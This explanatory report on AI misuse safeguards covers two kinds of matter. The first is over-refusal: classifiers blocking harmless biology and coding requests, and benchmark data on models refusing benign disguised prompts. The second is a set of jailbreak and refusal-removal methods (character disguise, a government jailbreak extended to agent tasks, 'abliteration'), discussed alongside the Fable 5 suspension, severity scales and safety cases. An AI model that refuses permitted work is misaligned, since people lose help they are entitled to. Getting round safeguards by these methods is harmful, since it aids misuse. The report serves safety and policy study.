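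The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, because a technique that gets only slightly past the boundary unlocks requests that were probably harmless anyway. In June 2026, shortly before Anthropic suspended Fable 5, Amazon researchers reported a bypass that Anthropic considers minor in this sense. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

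The classifiers' safety margin initially covered almost all of biology. At launch, an Anthropic product manager told Fortune (2026) that the company knew the model would block some benign requests at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the model's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the blocking also kept several organisations from fully evaluating the model.

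Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company reduced the problem in August. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, the system passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. The change should mostly help people asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

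Raising a classifier's threshold could easily cut the number of harmless requests it blocks by 85%, but it would also let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no miss rate. Without one, readers can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a higher threshold.

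### Testing with harmless requests

Researchers have built separate tests for over-refusal. An early one, XSTest, consists of clearly safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A typical prompt might ask how to kill a frozen computer program. OR-Bench, another widely used test, was among those Anthropic used to set the thresholds of its 2025 classifiers.

A newer test, BioTIER, measures whether models answer biology requests they should refuse and whether they refuse ones they should answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. Models should refuse 249 of them for everyone, and another 149 for everyone except verified researchers. They should always answer the remaining 144, some of which come close to dangerous topics.

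In SecureBio's tests of 52 models, the share of dangerous prompts refused ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model refused half. Nearly all the models answered almost every harmless prompt, and none answered fewer than 75%. The most cautious models refused more harmless prompts, but mostly ones near the boundary with dangerous topics. SecureBio concludes that defining that boundary more clearly could reduce both dangerous answers and needless refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro offers some support for this. Over three months, its refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added a new safeguard, while its answers to harmless prompts didn't get worse.

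However, BioTIER has only 144 harmless prompts, too few to detect the small error rates that matter at scale. By the rule of three, a model that answers all of them could still refuse up to about 2% of similar requests. That is 40 times the rate that caused half a million mistaken blocks in the earlier example.

Over-refusal tests also need to cover the whole system. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI ran its safety tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards. In normal use, classifiers can block harmless questions that the model would have answered.

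Many jailbreak tests include no harmless prompts, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) measured how misleading this can be. The researchers gave four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, then repeated the test with the text disguised by look-alike characters and placed inside a template stating that the text was encoded.

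| Model | Plain harmful requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused | Disguised harmful requests refused | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

A test with only disguised harmful requests would rank Llama first, even though Llama refused disguised harmless requests just as often. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the *harm gap*, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. Under the disguise, the gap was zero for Llama and 61 percentage points for Qwen.

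They also measured the harm gap at successive stages of a published training recipe. From the first stage to the last, refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance. The harm gap grew from 20 to 46 points, so the model became much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer who looked only at the harmful requests would have seen no progress, or even a slight decline.

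When the researchers put undisguised text into the same template, they found that the template, rather than the disguise, accounted for most of the loss on two of the models. The results also varied with the kind of disguise. Llama's gap was 18 points instead of zero with a different one. All four models are small, and the study doesn't show how large commercial systems behave.

Refusing all disguised text may be sensible, since arguably few people have an honest reason to disguise what they write. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this, but a provider could reasonably adopt such a policy for its most dangerous topics. A test should still distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that rejects an unfamiliar format. The same problem affects classifiers, because developers usually measure their false alarms on ordinary text. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% on ordinary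 conversations could have a far higher rate on code, rare languages or unusual formatting.

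## How reliable is reliable enough

No company has built a guardrail that stops every attack, so someone has to decide how many failures are acceptable. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about this so sharply that Claude Fable 5 went offline worldwide for almost three weeks.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for approved organisations. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), what happened next began with Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary. Axios' *How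 Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

The two sides describe June 12 differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Early that evening, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

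The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic made three promises in exchange: to find and fix security risks, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about any malicious use it detects. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

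### Fix it or withdraw it

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account in a post on X. He said the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, Tom's Hardware reported. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

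The argument for this position is reasonable. Anthropic had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public. Fable 5 is a Mythos-class model with stronger safeguards, so if people can bypass them, the reason for considering it safe to release no longer holds. An official said the government had singled out one company because no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

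Anthropic disputed both the facts and the standard. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and says that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic's later, more thorough tests showed that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight of the other models that Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could match the exploit code that Fable 5 had written for one of those flaws.

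Anthropic wrote that probably no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It instead tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to detect attackers through monitoring. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this monitoring. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, companies could hardly release any new models. Anthropic still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

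The public evidence about this jailbreak favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that about 100 security leaders wanted the government to reverse the ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model. However, Anthropic itself ran the comparison with other models and gave Moussouris the report. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only that the researchers had found minor flaws and left out the exploit code. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the concerns centred on Fable's ability to write such code, which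 security teams also use to understand and repair flaws.

How reasonable the government's demand was depends on its exact terms. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say there is no known way to build these, and the impossibility theorems partly support that view. A demand to fix one known jailbreak is much easier to meet, and Anthropic met it within 18 days. But a rule that suspends a model until its developer has fixed every known jailbreak would be very disruptive. If someone found a new one after every 30 days of service, and each suspension lasted 18 days, the model would be offline more than a third of the time. Defenders would lose access each time, even if attackers could get the same help from another model.

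A universal jailbreak would have been a much better reason to withdraw Fable 5, but Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had found one. An independent jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken the model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the jailbreak "alleged" and gives no figure for how many harmful requests it worked on, so readers can't tell whether it was universal. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites a stronger result from Anthropic's own documentation. The UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. CNAS describes the jailbreak the institute found in GPT-5.5 as universal, but doesn't use that word for this one.

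FAR.AI's tests in July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 either, but they left out adaptive attacks.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

During the dispute, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

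A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
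| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

Capability gain is how much the model adds to the attacker's knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting language models.

The four scores add up to an initial level. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and assigns CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is. Graders may raise the initial level but never lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another one, or if the model's output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, is severe enough to require a response by itself.

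The option to raise the level matters because adding scores can hide a serious danger. A narrow, unreliable and secret jailbreak that gives expert-level help may start with a lower total than a broad, easy and public one that gives only modest help. The floor prevents a company from lowering a calculated level it finds inconvenient, but it doesn't prevent the company from giving low scores on the axes to begin with.

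Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021, to show how capability gain depends on what other tools can do. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool or model can. The jailbreak is serious because the attacker gains something valuable. If a jailbreak gets a present-day model to find the same flaw, the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it.

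By the same reasoning, the technique Amazon reported would probably get a very low level, since Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same work. But the two sides disagreed mainly about that finding. The scale would have helped only if they had also agreed on who should run the comparison and which models to include.

Measuring severity against existing tools makes sense when a company is deciding what to do about one jailbreak, but it is less suitable for judging the industry as a whole. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, each with a public jailbreak. Each jailbreak has a capability gain of zero because an attacker could use the other four models instead. Every company could then give its own jailbreak the lowest severity level, even though fixing all five would take a dangerous ability away from attackers. The weakest guardrails can therefore lower the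 measured severity of jailbreaks across the industry. FAR.AI's estimate that breaking Grok 4.5's cybersecurity safeguards cost $24 suggests that this is a practical concern.

### Who should do the grading

The draft CJS scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber supports the idea but thinks it could repeat CVSS's mistakes. A CVSS score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected computer is exposed to them. The US government's cybersecurity agency has therefore stopped using these scores to decide how quickly federal agencies must fix flaws. Similarly, the CJS scale leaves out where a model is deployed, even though the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

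Resilient Cyber also objects that companies are writing the scale for their own products, and would prefer an independent body to run it. It argues that the most natural choice is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a project of the security organisation OWASP. The article's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project, which gives him a stake in the outcome, but the objection is still sound.

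Rich Barton-Cooper and Gleave also support the scale and want other companies to adopt it, for chemical and biological risks as well. They mainly object that developers grade the jailbreaks outsiders report to them, often by unpublished criteria. Developers have a reason to understate the results, because a company that advertises how well its model resists attack doesn't want to announce a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overrules the expert, they want its leaders to have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

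A severity scale is also of little use if nobody reads the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic accept such reports through bounty programmes, but participants must sign agreements that can prevent them from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness. But Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit a finding without such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

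In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports and notify all affected companies at once. Software security has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began accepting reports of flaws and coordinating fixes across companies.

CNAS would have the US government do the grading instead. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity. The proposal also has four axes. Three of them, universality, unlocks and diffusion, largely overlap with the CJS scale. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange, over a longer conversation or throughout a long agent task. Depth is a useful addition because a model that helps for one message is much less dangerous than one that works on an attack for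 hours.

CNAS would also match the response to the severity of the jailbreak. For a minor one, the developer might only need to block one technique. More serious ones could lead to identity checks for users or the withdrawal of the model. The government could help protect the systems that attackers are likely to target. If this process had existed in June, officials could have checked Anthropic's claim about other models before deciding on export controls. The process would still depend on testers working quickly and the government following their advice.

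In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and how easily an attacker can use the jailbreak. A standard shared by several companies would make it harder for one of them to choose criteria that suit its own model, although the companies would still be setting the criteria for jailbreaks of their own models.

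### Safety cases

A severity scale rates a jailbreak after someone has found it, but a developer has to judge before release whether a guardrail is good enough, expecting that people will eventually find jailbreaks. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptably low in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could make this argument for an AI assistant.

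The developer has red-teamers attack the guardrail to estimate how much effort it takes to get past it. Using this estimate, the developer calculates how much harm the assistant would add with a mathematical model that accounts for how many people would try to misuse it and how many the extra effort would deter. If the result is below an agreed limit, the developer releases the assistant and keeps updating the estimate, so that it can respond when a new attack pushes the risk towards the limit. Some jailbreaks may still work, but the developer claims that few enough attackers will find them, use them and go on to cause harm for the risk to stay below the limit.

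A simplified version of the calculation has four factors:

extra successful attacks per year = N × s × (1 − c) × u

Here N is the number of people a year who would use the model for a given crime, and s is the share of them willing to work to get past the guardrail. The provider catches a share c of those willing people before they get help, and u is the increase in the chance of success for those who do get it.

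Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a crime. Without the model, 1% would succeed, and with its full help, 5% would, so u is 4 percentage points. Getting past the guardrail takes about 50 hours. Only one person in 20 is willing to spend that long, and the provider catches 60% of these people before they finish.

| | No guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| People who attempt the crime | 1,000 | 1,000 |
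| Those willing to do the extra work | 1,000 | 50 |
| Those who get the model's help | 1,000 | 20 |
| Extra successful crimes per year | 40 | 0.8 |

The guardrail prevents 98% of the extra crimes, although anyone who spends 50 hours on it and avoids detection can get around it. A policy of zero jailbreaks would rule it out, which would probably be a mistake for a crime such as small-scale fraud, especially if a stricter guardrail would block many more harmless requests.

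But the result can change quickly. If an automated attack cuts the work to five hours, half of the attackers might be willing to do it, and the provider might catch only 20% of them in the shorter time. The model would then cause 16 extra crimes a year instead of 0.8.

A published jailbreak would be worse still, because others could get past the guardrail with nearly no work. About 82 of the 1,000 people would make their attempt in any given month. If the provider took a month to block the jailbreak and all of them used it, they would commit about 3.3 extra crimes, four times as many as the guardrail would normally allow in a year. If the provider blocked it within a day, the figure would be about 0.1. The provider's response time can therefore matter more than the time the first attacker took to find the jailbreak.

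The UK AI Security Institute recommends a similar approach in its *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). Developers should state what their safeguards have to achieve, describe the safeguards, and gather evidence that they are sufficient. They should also plan how to keep assessing the safeguards after release, and then explain why the evidence and the plan together are enough. Stating the requirement first makes it harder for a developer to run the tests and then pick a standard the model happens to meet.

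Red-teaming can roughly estimate the hours needed to find a jailbreak, but not how many people want to commit a crime or how patient they are. Developers have to estimate those from crime statistics, studies of past attacks and expert judgement. Since the formula multiplies its factors, errors multiply too. If N, s and u are each three times as high as the developer thinks, the true risk is 27 times the estimate. A safety case shows critics which assumption to challenge, though it doesn't remove this uncertainty.

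### When one success is too many

Now suppose the crime is an attack with a biological weapon that could kill a million people. Far fewer people would attempt it. Say there are 20 serious attempts a year, and the model's help raises the chance of success from almost zero to 1%. Without a guardrail, the model would cause one successful attack every five years on average.

If the guardrail again prevents 98% of these attacks, the rate falls to 0.004 a year, or one every 250 years, which still averages 4,000 deaths a year. Few people would accept that result, even though the guardrail is as effective as it was against the ordinary crime. To reduce the average to one death a year, it would have to stop all but one in 200,000 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

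Even the 98% is probably too optimistic, because most of it came from attackers who gave up. People prepared to spend years on a weapon are unlikely to be put off by 50 hours of work on a jailbreak. If all 20 persist and the provider still catches 60% of them, the guardrail prevents only 60% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, leaving 0.08 a year, or one every 12 or 13 years. Delay works best against casual attackers, who are also less likely to carry out a complicated project.

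Developers also can't correct their estimate for the biological attack by watching what happens. A company can count fraud cases and find out within months that its estimate was wrong. But by the rule of three, ten years without a successful biological attack would rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year. That would be poor evidence that the guardrail was working, because the rate without one is only 0.2 a year.

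A safety case can still be the right method for catastrophic harms. Demanding zero failures would not produce a perfect guardrail, and the calculation at least shows how much risk remains. But it also shows that making jailbreaks harder to find may not be enough. Developers can reduce the other factors too, for instance by giving the most dangerous abilities only to customers whose identity they have checked. They can also reduce how much the model can help, which would protect people even when every other safeguard fails.

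### Open-weight models and refusals that users can remove

For a model that anyone can download, this last factor is almost the only one left. The developer of an open-weight model can't watch what users do with it, ban them or require them to run a classifier. The model's trained refusals are the only guardrail that comes with it, and they are easy to remove. Qi and colleagues removed most of Llama 2's refusals with six small training updates, and Arditi and colleagues removed refusals without training, by editing the refusal direction out of the activations.

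That edit is now commonly called *abliteration*, and a company has named itself after it. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, reports that the company released its new version in October 2026, the same week that researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about seven in ten websites. The company's customers don't need to know how to jailbreak a model. In the formula, s is close to 1 and c is close to zero.

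Open-weight models are also becoming more capable. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers say China's use of such models is helping it close the gap with the United States. As open-weight models improve, an attacker gains less by jailbreaking a well-guarded commercial model.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model can't reveal what it never learned, however a user prompts or edits it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then training the models from scratch. They used a list of keywords to find documents that might be dangerous, then a classifier to check those more closely. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

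The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back, as an attacker would. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on as many as 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 3,000 books. Filtering worked more than ten times better than the comparison methods, which try to make a model safe after its main training. The filtered models also did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated abilities.

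Refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in the model, so an attacker who removes the refusals gains access to it. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to collect it and teach it to the model, which takes expertise that a novice lacks. An attacker who already has a large, well-chosen collection of texts on biological weapons also needs the model less.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best when the information is hard to find, and a provider that offers web search with its model still needs other guardrails.

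Filters also remove harmless text. Suppose 10,000 of the 100 million documents in a collection are dangerous, and the filter wrongly removes 0.5% of the rest. It discards about 500,000 harmless documents, 50 for every dangerous one. If all the mistakes fall on biology texts, which make up 2% of the collection, the model loses a quarter of them. As with classifiers, the people most affected are likely to be scientists with good reasons to ask. Developers can exempt verified researchers from a classifier, but a model that never learned the material can't explain it to anyone.

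Filtering may also work better for some subjects than others. Making a particular pathogen more dangerous depends partly on specific facts, which a filter can look for. Hacking depends more on a general understanding of software, and a model that learns to find and fix bugs also learns much of what it needs to exploit them.

Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from a model's training, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90% to 80%. Its failure rate has doubled, from 10% to 20%. But if the developer's previous model scored 35%, the filtered model is still far better at hacking.

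Those scores alone wouldn't show how much safety the developer had gained. Losing 10 points could matter a lot if they came from the most difficult attacks, but it would matter much less if they came from tasks that an attacker could complete with another try or a little guidance. Defenders would also lose these skills, many of which they use to check their own systems.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't correct the filtering afterwards. When officials objected to Fable 5, Anthropic took it offline within hours and later returned it with a new classifier. But nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so anything dangerous the filtering missed stays in those copies even if the developer releases a new version.
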